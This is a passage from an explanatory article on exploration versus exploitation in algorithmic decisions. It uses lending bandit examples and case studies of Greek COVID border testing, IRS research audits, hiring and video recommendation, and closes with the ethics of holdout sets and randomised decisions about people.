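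After each outcome, the lender recalculates the bound. If band B's true repayment rate is 60%, the bound falls below 70% after about 43 more loans, and the lender stops lending to the band, having lost about $4,300. If the true rate is 75%, the estimate itself reaches 70% after about 100 more loans. These are typical results, and bad luck could still lead the lender to stop lending to a good band. Standard versions of the algorithm therefore use a margin that grows slowly with the total number of decisions, so that they eventually try a rejected option again.

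In **Thompson sampling**, the lender represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible repayment rates, draws one rate at random, and acts as if it were true. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes the usual version for outcomes that either succeed or fail. This version starts from the distribution Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second.

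After 30 repayments and 20 defaults, the distribution for band B's repayment rate is Beta(31, 21). The lender draws a rate from this distribution for each applicant and approves the loan if the draw exceeds 70%, which happens with a probability of 5.9%. If an approved applicant repays, the next applicant's chance of approval rises to 7.2%, and if they default, it falls to 4.0%.

Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. In an example with three actions from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), these probabilities are about 82%, 0% and 18%. The algorithm doesn't waste trials on the second action, which is almost certainly not the best, whereas ε-greedy would keep trying it.

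### What the regret rates assume

*Online Learning* (2018) explains that regret grows in proportion to T when ε is constant. Even after the lender has learned that both bands are worth approving, it still rejects 5% of each, which costs $125,000 in every round of 20,000 applicants. The usual solution is to reduce ε over time. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a schedule in which ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far. Regret then grows only in proportion to log T, but the lender can set this schedule only if it knows a lower limit on the difference in payoff between the best action and the next best.

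UCB can be run without knowing that difference. Its regret over T decisions with K actions is at most of the order of √(KT ln T), and at most of the order of log T if the difference stays fixed. Researchers first proved a logarithmic bound on the regret of Thompson sampling in 2012, almost 80 years after William Thompson proposed the method. When T rises from 10,000 to a million, regret proportional to T is multiplied by 100, regret proportional to √T by 10, and regret proportional to log T by only 1.5.

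These basic results ignore differences between cases. When payoffs depend linearly on d features, known algorithms achieve regret of about d√T for any sequence of cases. According to *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017), regret of about log T is possible if cases are drawn independently from a fixed population and few of them lie close to the decision boundary. For yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) reduces the factor of d to √d.

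The rates therefore hold only if the model has the right form and the relation between features and outcomes doesn't drift. The 2026 result also assumes that past decisions don't affect which cases arrive next. That assumption fails if a lender's refusals discourage people from applying.

### When rejection teaches nothing

In the clinic's problem, both actions produce data, but a lender's rejections always pay $0 and reveal nothing. Any model that wrongly recommends rejecting a band is a decoy, because it correctly predicts that rejection pays $0. Computer scientists call this one-sided form of the problem "apple tasting", after a 2000 paper by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, because a person sorting apples can find out whether one is good only by tasting it.

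Pacchiano and colleagues designed a method for lenders that use neural networks, for which uncertainty is harder to calculate than for a simple average. The method, called PLOT, asks whether the model would accept an applicant if it had already seen that applicant repay. For each batch of applicants, the lender takes these steps:

1. Fit a model to the outcomes of all approved cases.
2. Find the applicants this model would reject, and select a random share of them.
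3. Add the selected applicants to the training data with the made-up label "repaid", and fit a second model.
4. Approve everyone whom the second model accepts.
5. Discard the made-up labels, and record the real outcomes of the approved applicants.

A made-up label has a larger effect where the lender has fewer similar records. Suppose the model averages the records in each band. One extra repayment would raise band B from 30/50 to 31/51, still below the 70% threshold. The label would have to count as 17 repayments to take the band over it. If the band had 2,000 records at the same repayment rate, the label would have to count as 667.

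Pacchiano and colleagues proved that regret grows only logarithmically if the label has a suitable weight that increases over time. The proof assumes that outcomes are immediate and that every applicant's true chance of repayment differs from the threshold by at least a known amount, although in practice many applicants are borderline.

Tests in 2021 used two public data sets, a set of handwritten digits, and networks with only two layers of 40 units. PLOT gave each made-up label the weight of one ordinary record. It matched or beat a greedy algorithm, ε-greedy and a version of UCB for neural networks, and its results varied less between runs than those of the greedy algorithm and UCB. Among cases that the first model rejected, PLOT was three to five times more likely to accept a good one than a bad one.

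*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model, a logistic regression, whose confidence intervals are easy to compute. In one version of the simulation, the lender makes exploratory loans each quarter to randomly chosen applicants whose 95% interval includes the threshold, until an exploration budget runs out. Groups that lenders excluded in the past have fewer records and so wider intervals, which means they tend to get more of these loans even though the rule doesn't mention groups. Lee and colleagues report that such exploration can improve measures of fairness without reducing the lender's returns. When they simulated data without bias, all the methods performed similarly.

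However, exploration doesn't always improve results. Pacchiano and colleagues cite 2007 tests on spam filters in which a plain greedy algorithm did better than the original apple-tasting method.

### Can varied applicants do the exploring?

A greedy lender may learn enough without deliberately exploring if its applicants are varied. Suppose its model gives too little weight to income. The people it approves still differ in income, so the lender can learn from their repayments how much income matters and correct the weight when it next refits the model.

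Bastani and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires a positive number λ₀ such that, for every direction u,

the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] is at least λ₀

X is the list of a case's features, and the indicator 1{…} keeps only cases on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much those cases reveal about the combination of features they are least informative about. The condition means that, wherever a mistaken model places the boundary, the cases on each side vary enough to estimate every weight. With two actions, linear payoffs and few cases near the true boundary, a greedy algorithm's regret then grows only like log T, the best possible rate.

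Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, showed that a little variation in the cases can be enough for a greedy algorithm to perform well. In their model, an adversary chooses the features of every case, and random noise with standard deviation σ is then added. If one set of weights applies to all options, as when a bank must choose one of several applicants for a loan, greedy regret is at most of the order of √(Td)/σ². If each option has its own weights, the algorithm also needs some initial data on every option. The amount doesn't depend on T, but without it regret can grow in proportion to T. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proved that, under similar conditions, hardly any algorithm can do much better than a greedy one.

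Greedy algorithms have also done well in tests. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison on 524 public data sets, in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of them.

But lending decisions easily violate the conditions. A credit model normally includes a constant, which sets the overall level of predicted repayment. If the constant is low enough, the model puts every applicant below the threshold, so nobody is on the approved side of the boundary. Covariate diversity rules this out by assumption. The two-band example also violates the conditions, because everyone in band B gets the same prediction.

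Variety is also not enough if the model has the wrong form. Valdrighi and colleagues' counterexample satisfies covariate diversity with λ₀ = 0.1, but retraining still fails because the one-parameter model can't fit both kinds of applicant. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy algorithms fail on almost all problems where the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar payoffs. This suggests lenders with very flexible models should rely less on natural variety.

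Ordinary business constraints can make decisions vary for a time. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) notes that a seller with limited stock keeps changing its prices as the stock runs down, which can reveal how demand responds. But an online retailer that bids nothing for advertisements gets no data on clicks, so it stops learning about them.

Requiring every option to be used doesn't guarantee learning either. In an example from *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025), each of two products must earn a minimum revenue, and each suits a different type of customer. A greedy seller can offer each product to the wrong type, meet both minimums, and earn half of what it could.

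Developers often train language models to stay close to an earlier model that chooses its outputs partly at random. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proved that, in bandit problems with such a constraint, an algorithm needs no extra exploration if the constraint keeps it close enough to a random reference policy. Deliberate exploration becomes more useful as the constraint weakens.

An organisation that is unsure whether its cases are varied enough could use Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm. The algorithm starts greedily and tests whether the data on each action are becoming informative fast enough. If they aren't, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm. The organisation can then see which action lacks data and may decide to drop that action instead of exploring it.

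### Late outcomes, batches and drift

The examples above assumed that the lender learns each outcome before the next decision. Suppose the lender must instead decide on 10,000 applications from band B before the first loan falls due. UCB makes the same decision for every applicant, so it approves all 10,000. If the band repays at 60%, the lender loses $1 million, compared with $4,300 when outcomes are immediate. Thompson sampling makes a separate draw for each applicant and approves about 590, so the lender loses $59,000.

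The lender can limit the damage by counting each pending loan as if it had already returned the expected result. Each approval in band B then adds one record and 0.6 of a repayment. The estimate stays at 60%, but the margin shrinks. After 43 approvals the bound falls below 70%, and the lender stops approving loans in the band. When the real outcomes arrive, they replace the assumed ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, explains that a system that allocated COVID-19 tests at Greece's borders used such updates because it fixed each day's tests in advance and waited up to 48 hours for results.

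When conditions change for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's decisions, old records become misleading. The algorithm can respond by using a sliding window, which includes only recent records (the Greek system used the last 14 days), or by discounting, which keeps all records but gives older ones less weight. Both methods make estimates less precise, and a window must be longer than the delay before outcomes arrive, or it will contain no outcomes.

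Forgetting also makes UCB explore again. Suppose the lender has closed band B after 100 loans, of which 60% were repaid. The upper bound is 69.6%. If the lender discounts old records by 20% per round, the 100 records count as 80 in the next round. The bound rises to 70.7%, and the lender tries the band again. A greedy lender would still estimate 60% and keep rejecting everyone in the band.

Keskin and Zeevi proved that a greedy algorithm can keep a wrong belief even when the quantity it is trying to learn fluctuates randomly. In their model, the algorithm escapes the wrong belief if that quantity drifts away from the uninformative point fast enough. They also proved that limiting the algorithm's memory in a suitable way can prevent incomplete learning without deliberate exploration. But every decision in their setting produces an observation, so the result does not help a lender that has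 stopped lending to band B.

### Biased averages

A simple average of data from an adaptive algorithm can be misleading. Choosing applicants by their recorded features leaves each band's repayment rate correct within one round, but over several rounds early outcomes determine how much more data the lender collects.

Suppose band B repays at 75%. The lender makes one loan, and makes a second only if the borrower repays the first.

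| Outcomes | Probability | Average repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default, then no second loan | 25% | 0% |
| Repayment, then default | 18.75% | 50% |
| Repayment, then repayment | 56.25% | 100% |

The expected average is 65.6%, more than 9 points too low. A bad start ends the experiment, so no later loans can raise the average, whereas a good start leads to another loan that may lower it. The bias shrinks with more data, but the algorithm may never collect more from a band it abandoned early.

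Inverse propensity weighting corrects the bias if every round has some randomness. Suppose the lender makes the second loan with 20% probability after a default. The simple average is still too low, at 67.5%. If the lender gives the second loan's outcome five times the weight when it follows a default, adds the first loan's outcome and divides by two, the expected result is exactly 75%. The propensity now depends on past outcomes as well as on the applicant.

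As evidence accumulates, an algorithm may give an action a very small probability, so a few late records with large weights can dominate the estimate. One remedy is to multiply each round's weighted outcome by the square root of the action's probability in that round, add up the results, and divide by the sum of those square roots. This keeps the noise similar from round to round, so ordinary confidence intervals are more reliable.

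Even fitting a regression requires more care with adaptive data. Bastani and colleagues point out that the cases assigned to an action are no longer independent, because earlier outcomes influenced which cases the algorithm assigned to it. Den Boer and Zwart cite a 1982 theorem showing that a linear regression still finds the true weights if the information about the least-explored combination of features grows without limit, and faster than the logarithm of the information about the most-explored one.

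UCB normally approves or rejects each applicant with certainty, so the applicants it rejects have a propensity (probability of approval) of zero, and weighting can't correct for their absence from the repayment data. A lender that wants to use its records to evaluate other policies could choose Thompson sampling, which provides a propensity for every decision, or approve a small random share of the applicants that UCB would reject.

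## What has exploration achieved in border testing, tax audits, hiring and online platforms?

In August and September 2020, Greece could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19 at its borders. Officials didn't learn whether untested travellers were infected, so their choice of whom to test also determined what data they would have the following week. Tax agencies, employers and video platforms face the same problem when they choose whom to audit, whom to interview and what to recommend. The type of evidence on exploration differs across these four settings.

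| Setting | Decision | How the method explores | Comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek borders | Whom to test | Some tests go to types of traveller whose risk is uncertain | Random testing, and rules based on public figures | Live system, with the alternatives estimated from its records |
| US tax audits | Which returns to audit | Random draws that favour high-risk returns | Greedy, UCB and purely random selection | Replay of old audits |
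| Hiring | Whom to interview | A bonus for applicants unlike earlier ones | Recruiters, and models trained on past hires | Replay of old applications |
| Online video | What to recommend | Some places go to new videos | The same platform with less exploration | Live experiment |

### Border testing in Greece

From 6 August to 1 November 2020, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test for COVID-19 at all 40 of Greece's points of entry. It allocated each day's tests using earlier test results and a form that every household had to submit at least 24 hours before arriving (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*).

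Once a week, a regression sorted travellers into types, keeping only the distinctions that helped to predict a positive test. It could have used age and sex, but all summer it defined types only by country and region. Each day, Eva estimated the share of travellers of each type who were infected, using the past two weeks of test results.

These estimates could be misleading for types of traveller with few tests, because only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive. If one of the first 50 travellers of some type is infected, the raw rate is 2%, ten times the average. Eva used empirical Bayes, which moves each type's estimate towards the average, and moves it most where there are few tests. If the average counts as much as 1,000 earlier tests with 2 positives, the estimate for the type with 50 tests is 3/1,050, or 0.29%. A type with 100 positives in 5,000 tests also has a raw rate of 2%,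 but its estimate would be 102/6,000, or 1.7%.

Eva gave each type a risk score that rose with both its estimated prevalence and the uncertainty of that estimate, much as an upper confidence bound does. It allocated tests by these scores, within each port's limits. Some tests therefore went to types with a moderate but very uncertain estimate. Bastani and colleagues report that such tests could look wasteful to officials, so the officials' dashboards showed how high the true rate might plausibly be. Eva used the test results, which came back in 24 to 48 hours, in its next estimates.

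Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues estimated what it would have found by applying inverse propensity weighting to Eva's records. They could do this because Eva selected people by type and used no other personal information, so travellers of the same type at the same port on the same day had the same chance of being tested.

Suppose that over a season a port receives 20,000 travellers of a risky type, 1% of them infected, and 80,000 of a safer type, 0.1% of them infected. Eva gives 15,000 tests to the risky type and 5,000 to the safer type, and finds 150 + 5 = 155 infected people. Random testing with the same 20,000 tests would test 20% of all travellers. Under Eva, a risky traveller has a 75% chance of being tested, so each positive result from that type counts as 0.20/0.75 = 0.267 in the estimate for random testing. A safer traveller has a 6.25% chance, so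 each positive result counts as 0.20/0.0625 = 3.2. The estimate is 150 × 0.267 + 5 × 3.2 = 56 infected people, which is correct, but more than a quarter of it comes from only five positive tests.

The same approach gave estimates for three rules that tested travellers in proportion to public statistics for their country of origin. The table shows the ratio of infected travellers Eva found to those each alternative would have found with the same number of tests.

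| Alternative | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Cases per head | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Deaths per head | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Share of tests that are positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

In the peak season, random testing would have needed 85% more tests at each port to match Eva. The advantage shrank in October because fewer people arrived and Greece could test 31% of them, up from 18%, which left less to gain from choosing whom to test. October's gains over testing based on public figures could also have been due to chance.

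None of these ratios measures how many infections exploration itself caught. A greedy version of Eva, which always tested the types with the highest estimated prevalence, would probably have beaten random testing too, at least at first. Bastani and colleagues argue that within a few days a greedy version would have had no recent results for many moderate-risk types, and could have missed a sudden rise in one of them. This argument for exploring is convincing for a disease that spreads quickly.

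The evidence is stronger that Greece needed to collect its own data. Bastani and colleagues tried to predict from public statistics whether more than 0.5% of a country's travellers were infected. Four models had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about as good as guessing, and a fifth that also used the country's identity reached 0.62. Noise may explain part of the failure, because the models were predicting Eva's estimates rather than the true rates. Public case counts also typically lagged infections among travellers by nine days.

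Greek officials also used Eva's estimates as advice when they decided which countries' travellers needed a negative test before travel. They applied this requirement to ten countries. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting early kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of those Eva caught in the peak season. The requirement also caused policy-induced drift. It reduced prevalence among the people who still came, so later test results no longer showed what would happen if Greece dropped it.

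### Can the same audits raise revenue and measure evasion?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used exploration for longer. Its National Research Program audits a sample of individual tax returns, drawn at random within groups defined by income and other characteristics. The agency uses the results to help estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time, and to train DIF, its established score for selecting returns to audit. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, explain that the data for DIF exclude ordinary audits, which target suspicious returns. The score's earlier selections therefore can't distort its training data.

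The price is that many random audits find nothing. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could bring in money and measure the tax gap as well. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The agency audits a small number of returns with the highest predictions, if it chooses to.
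3. It converts the other predictions into scores and groups returns with similar scores into bins.
4. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin at random, favouring bins with high scores, and then draws a return at random from that bin.
5. It weights every result by the inverse of that return's chance of selection.

Suppose the agency has 600 audits for 10,000 returns in three bins. It gives 10% of the draws to a low-risk bin of 6,000 returns, 30% to a middle bin of 3,000 and 60% to a high-risk bin of 1,000. The chances of an audit are then 1%, 6% and 36%, and the weights are 100, 16.7 and 2.8. Most audits go to the returns expected to yield the most revenue, but some low-risk returns are still audited. Each bin must hold at least as many returns as there are draws, so that it can't run out. A setting in the conversion at step 3 can spread the draws more evenly, which improves the estimate,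 or concentrate them more, which raises revenue.

To test the method, Henderson and colleagues replayed the IRS's random audits of returns from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, an algorithm could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and saw the results a year later. Because the IRS had audited all of these returns, they knew what any choice would have earned without estimating missing outcomes. They repeated the replay on 20 random subsets of the data.

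| Method | Revenue | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Upper confidence bound | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ε-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
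| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bias is the average difference between the estimate of average under-reporting and the truth, and spread is how much the estimate varied between subsets. All the methods except random selection earned similar amounts, with overlapping confidence intervals, so exploring did not clearly raise or lower revenue. The greedy algorithm earned the most, perhaps because the mix of tax returns changed enough from year to year to give it variety, as theorems on greedy algorithms would suggest. But its estimate of under-reporting was biased, and a random sample of only 10% cut that bias by more than half.

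Adaptive Bin Sampling removed almost all the bias, but in any one year its estimate could still be further from the truth than the greedy or ε-greedy estimate. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, was 31% for the highest-revenue version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for the greedy algorithm and 10% for ε-greedy. One reason is that Adaptive Bin Sampling estimates each year afresh, whereas the models reuse data from earlier years. Henderson and colleagues still prefer it because the IRS treats unbiased estimates as a policy priority. An agency can reduce random error by averaging over years or doing more audits, but averaging doesn't remove bias, and the greedy algorithm's own audits would not reveal how large its bias is.

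The upper confidence bound algorithm audited more people with high incomes than the greedy algorithm did, but didn't collect more from them. Henderson and colleagues think it failed to separate uncertainty that more audits would reduce from variation that would remain. Predictions for high earners had larger errors, partly because the results of their audits vary so much, and the algorithm explored more where errors were larger.

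A replay can't show how people would respond if the IRS changed its methods. Taxpayers might become more honest if they expected an audit, or learn to avoid whatever raised their score. The revenue figures are useful for comparing methods but don't predict what the IRS would collect, also because the ordinary audits that collect most of the money are narrower than research audits.

### Do the random audits continue?

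They do, on a much smaller scale. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the US Congress's audit agency), gives the approximate size of the research sample for each tax year.

| Tax year | Returns in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 | 12,800 |
| 2007 to 2014 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2015 | 14,200 |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
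| 2019 | 8,000, half of them selected by a new method |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The IRS blamed declining resources for the cuts and told GAO that it expected the sample to stay at 4,000. Since tax year 2020, it has used only the new method. A model groups returns by how much an audit might reveal about new kinds of evasion, and the agency draws 1,500 at random from these groups, so that every return has some chance of selection. It picks the other 2,500 because a model predicts that an audit would find a lot of unpaid tax. The part of the sample that can represent all taxpayers has therefore fallen from 14,200 returns to 1,500. If both samples were equally efficient, the standard error of an estimate would be about three times as large.

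The IRS's labels for the two parts come from bandit theory. The IRS's *4.22.5 Campus Compliance Operations Site* (2026), a manual for examiners dated 20 August, lists tracking codes for "AI Select_Explore" and "AI Select_Exploit" returns, with the "Explore" codes running up to tax year 2030. It requires staff to open an examination of every sampled return and confirms that the results will train future selection models, including DIF. The manual shows that the programme is still in force, but codes for future years don't guarantee any particular number of audits. A separate section, the IRS's *4.22.3 Classification of NRP Returns* (2023), replaced "randomly" with "statistically" in its description of how the agency selects returns for the research sample.

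Smaller samples matter most when the agency wants to know about particular groups. The sample used to include more than 2,500 claims a year for a tax credit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. The IRS told GAO it was looking for ways to fill such gaps with ordinary audits. That would add many records, but the agency chooses returns for ordinary audits because they look suspicious. Unless it can correct for how it chose them, using these records would bring back the selection bias that the random audits were meant to avoid.

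Random selection also can't correct for hidden income that examiners miss. Examiners differ in how much they find, so the IRS estimates what the best examiner would have found in each case. For tax years 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised estimated under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Nearly half of the total is therefore income tax that no auditor detected. The method needs each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, which is harder with a small sample.

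The IRS finished documenting the sampling method in August 2025, but work on a process for validating the models was on hold as of May 2025, according to GAO's updates on the recommendations in its *Tax Gap* (2024). The IRS's plan for evaluating the new sample includes measuring how many audits lead to no change in tax. On that measure alone, the exploratory part of the sample would look bad even if it were working as intended, because it deliberately includes returns that may turn out to be correct. The plan sensibly includes other measures, such as how well the models predicted the number of audits without a change.

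### Feeding audit results back into the models

Unlike naively updated models, several newer IRS models hardly learn from audits at all. The IRS's inspector general, TIGTA, examined models for individuals, mid-sized corporations and large partnerships in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). The models look for unusual patterns in current tax returns and don't always use the results of past audits. An unusual return may be honest, so such a model can keep recommending audits that find nothing. In a pilot of a model for selecting individual returns, audits found more tax per hour than before, but more of them ended with no change to the return. At the time of the report, the IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

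TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to refine its models and monitor the models for drift. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new guidance from the Treasury. This is difficult partly because audit results arrive late. The model that suggests issues to examine in individual returns finishes its yearly run before most of the audits have ended, and the corporate audits that closed in fiscal 2023 took more than a year on average.

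Using audit results could also create a feedback loop like the one that keeps the lender out of band B. TIGTA suggests that if an issue consistently proves unproductive, the IRS should refine the model to stop recommending it. This would avoid wasted audits, but if people later started cheating on that issue, the model would have no audit data showing the change. It would help to follow another of TIGTA's suggestions and study productive issues that examiners added after the model had missed them. These issues can reveal some of what the model misses, but examiners don't choose them at random, so the IRS would need the random part of the research sample to estimate how common the problem is.

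The supply of audit results is also shrinking. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to officials, staff cuts would mean fewer audits and so less data to train models or retrain them when tax law changes. The IRS had 27,217 examination and collection staff at the end of fiscal 2024 and 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy. CFO Brew reports that new audits of individual returns fell by 30% between fiscal 2024 and 2025. Neither figure shows how many of the lost audits were random.

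The published estimates are also getting old. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the latest figures are projections from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and that an update due in autumn 2025 was still delayed in 2026. The head of the IRS has questioned how useful the estimates are. Without newer ones, policymakers will find it harder to tell whether the staff cuts have increased evasion.

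### Interviewing unfamiliar applicants

An employer that trains a model on past hires faces the same problem of selective labels as a lender. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) studied applications for professional jobs at a large US company. They built algorithms to decide whom to interview, and counted an interview as successful if the company then hired the applicant. Some algorithms picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of success. Another, a form of UCB, added a bonus for people whose characteristics were rare in the data.

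In a replay of the company's applications, algorithms with and without an exploration bonus both selected people with a higher hiring rate than those the recruiters had chosen. The exploring algorithm more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, from about 10% under the recruiters. The algorithms without a bonus selected far fewer of them than the recruiters had. In simulations where the quality of different groups of applicants changed, the exploring algorithm also learned about these changes better.

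This replay is weaker evidence than the one with tax audits, because the company interviewed only some of the applicants and Li, Raymond and Bergman had to estimate the outcomes for the rest. They did so by weighting the applicants who were interviewed and by using the fact that some recruiters let more people through than others. Being hired also reflects the interviewers' judgement, so an algorithm that predicts it well may find people the interviewers like, who won't necessarily do the job best.

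### Measuring the value of exploration on a video platform

A video platform explores when it recommends a new video that few people have watched. The viewer may well have preferred a proven favourite, but the platform finds out which new videos are good and can later recommend them widely.

An ordinary randomised experiment can miss this benefit entirely. Suppose a platform shows more new videos to half its users, which reduces their viewing time by 0.5%. The good videos it discovers then raise everyone's viewing time by 1%, including the control group's. The experiment shows a loss of 0.5%, although the users shown more new videos watch 0.5% more than before. The Los Angeles patrol trial had a similar flaw, because both of its methods used the same crime records.

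Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this problem on one of the largest short-video platforms by dividing the videos as well as the users. A treatment group of, say, 5% of users received recommendations only from its own 5% of the videos, and a control group of the same size had a separate 5%. Whatever the platform learned about a video from the treatment group could then help only that group. The researchers found that exploration increased the number of videos that went on to attract a given number of positive reactions.

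A separate experiment tested whether viewers benefit from a larger supply of such videos by removing a random part of the catalogue for some users. A larger catalogue was associated with greater long-term satisfaction. The evidence for both steps therefore comes from live experiments, but the link between them is indirect, because videos that users find only through exploration may be worth more or less to them than videos removed at random.

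A drawback of this design is that users in the experiment choose from a small fraction of the catalogue, so their experience differs from that of ordinary users, and the value of discovering one more good video may differ too. A lender could use the same design by dividing its applicants into separate pools and training a model on each. The early losses would come from the pool with random approvals, and only that pool's model would be trained on them.

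## Is it acceptable to randomise decisions about people, and what are the alternatives?

The main objection to exploration is that it knowingly gives some people what looks like the worse decision. A viewer who gets an unproven video loses only a minute or two, but a patient may lose far more if the hospital deliberately withholds a risk score from their doctor.

Medical researchers usually answer this objection with clinical equipoise. If experts don't know which of two treatments is better, doctors aren't knowingly giving anyone the worse one. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* points out that a holdout set can't rely on equipoise for long. Once a hospital knows that a score helps patients, it also knows that withholding the score is worse for them. If the score doesn't help, the hospital has no reason to use it. A holdout set is therefore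 easiest to defend when the hospital first introduces a score and nobody yet knows whether it helps.

### Who pays for a holdout set?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that not using a holdout set also harms people. A holdout set confines the harm to the patients in it, whereas the alternatives leave everyone with a less accurate score. They conclude that in many circumstances it is unethical not to use one.

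The earlier hospital example supports them. A patient who doesn't yet know who will be held out faces a 14% risk of a bad outcome with the holdout set and an average risk of 30% with naive refitting, so the patient would sensibly choose the holdout set.

But the hospital could keep using its first score. If nothing in the outside world changes, the risk is then only 10%, and a holdout set would raise it to 14% for no benefit. The reply therefore holds only if there is outside drift, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume. Scotland's emergency admission model predicted about equally well for years without an update, so a hospital shouldn't simply assume drift. It may still need a small holdout set to check for drift, because the score's measured accuracy also changes when doctors act on it.

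The patients who bear the burden of being held out are also not quite the ones who benefit, because their data is used to build next year's score. Later groups benefit from earlier ones, but the first group gets nothing in return, because its score came from data that no score had influenced.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes leaving a patient without a score does finite harm, which a large enough benefit to others can outweigh. If it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital has to use a less accurate score for everyone.

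Severe illness usually makes both a missing score and a wrong score more dangerous, so severity doesn't settle whether a holdout set is acceptable. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* compares two systems. General practitioners use Scotland's emergency admission score alongside much else they know about a patient, and the emergency it predicts may be months away. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates the risk of sepsis every 15 minutes for people already in hospital, who could die within hours if an alarm is missed. The paper finds a holdout set defensible for the first but a gross violation of research ethics for the second, even with consent, since such patients are too vulnerable to give it freely. This objection is persuasive if the alarm works, but a randomised trial would be easier to justify if nobody has shown that it does.

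### Loans and audits

Exploration in lending can harm borrowers, even though it gives them something they asked for. A borrower who defaults may face fees, debt collectors and a damaged credit record. If the lender makes 500 exploratory loans in band B, 125 borrowers default if the band repays at 75%, and 200 if it repays at 60%. The $700 that the lender counts as its loss on each default doesn't include the borrower's losses.

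Real figures can be much worse. Kozodoi and colleagues studied the 1,967 unscored loans mentioned earlier, which the company made in Spain. Of these, 66% went bad (the borrower fell at least three months behind), compared with 39% of its ordinary loans. The company normally approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. If loans to the applicants it would have approved anyway went bad at the usual 39% rate, roughly 73% to 84% of the other loans went bad. Approving such people at random doesn't help most of them, which is another reason to explore near the threshold and with small loans.

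A lender could waive the debts of exploratory borrowers who default, but it could not tell them beforehand without making the data less useful. Borrowers who knew would have less reason to repay, so their records would no longer show how ordinary loans turn out.

A random tax audit burdens taxpayers without benefiting them, and more than half of the purely random audits in the US replay found little or no unpaid tax. The agency can't make these audits voluntary, because people with something to hide would refuse. The best defence is that the burden is limited, everyone has a known chance of being selected, and random audits are the only check on a model that might otherwise select the same kinds of honest people every year. The agency could also pay people for their time after an audit that finds nothing. This would distort the data less than waiving debts, because the taxpayer has already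 filed the return.

An extra border test is easier to justify than a loan or an audit. It takes a traveller a few minutes, and although a positive result may be unwelcome, it protects other people.

### Can people consent?

Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices but can bias the holdout set. Suppose half the patients have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk, for reasons missing from the records. If the healthier half are twice as likely to volunteer, the average risk in the holdout set is 46.7% instead of 50%, and recruiting more volunteers at the same rates doesn't remove the bias.

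*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* also considers choosing whole hospitals or regions at random for the hold-out set. Everyone in one place then gets the same care, but care depends on where people live, and a few hospitals may not represent the country. In the UK, a hospital may not need consent to train a model on health records or to use one in care. Withholding a score is harder to justify without consent, because patients may reasonably expect their doctor to use every available tool. The paper accepts random selection without individual consent only where serious immediate harm is unlikely, and warns that such selection could damage trust.

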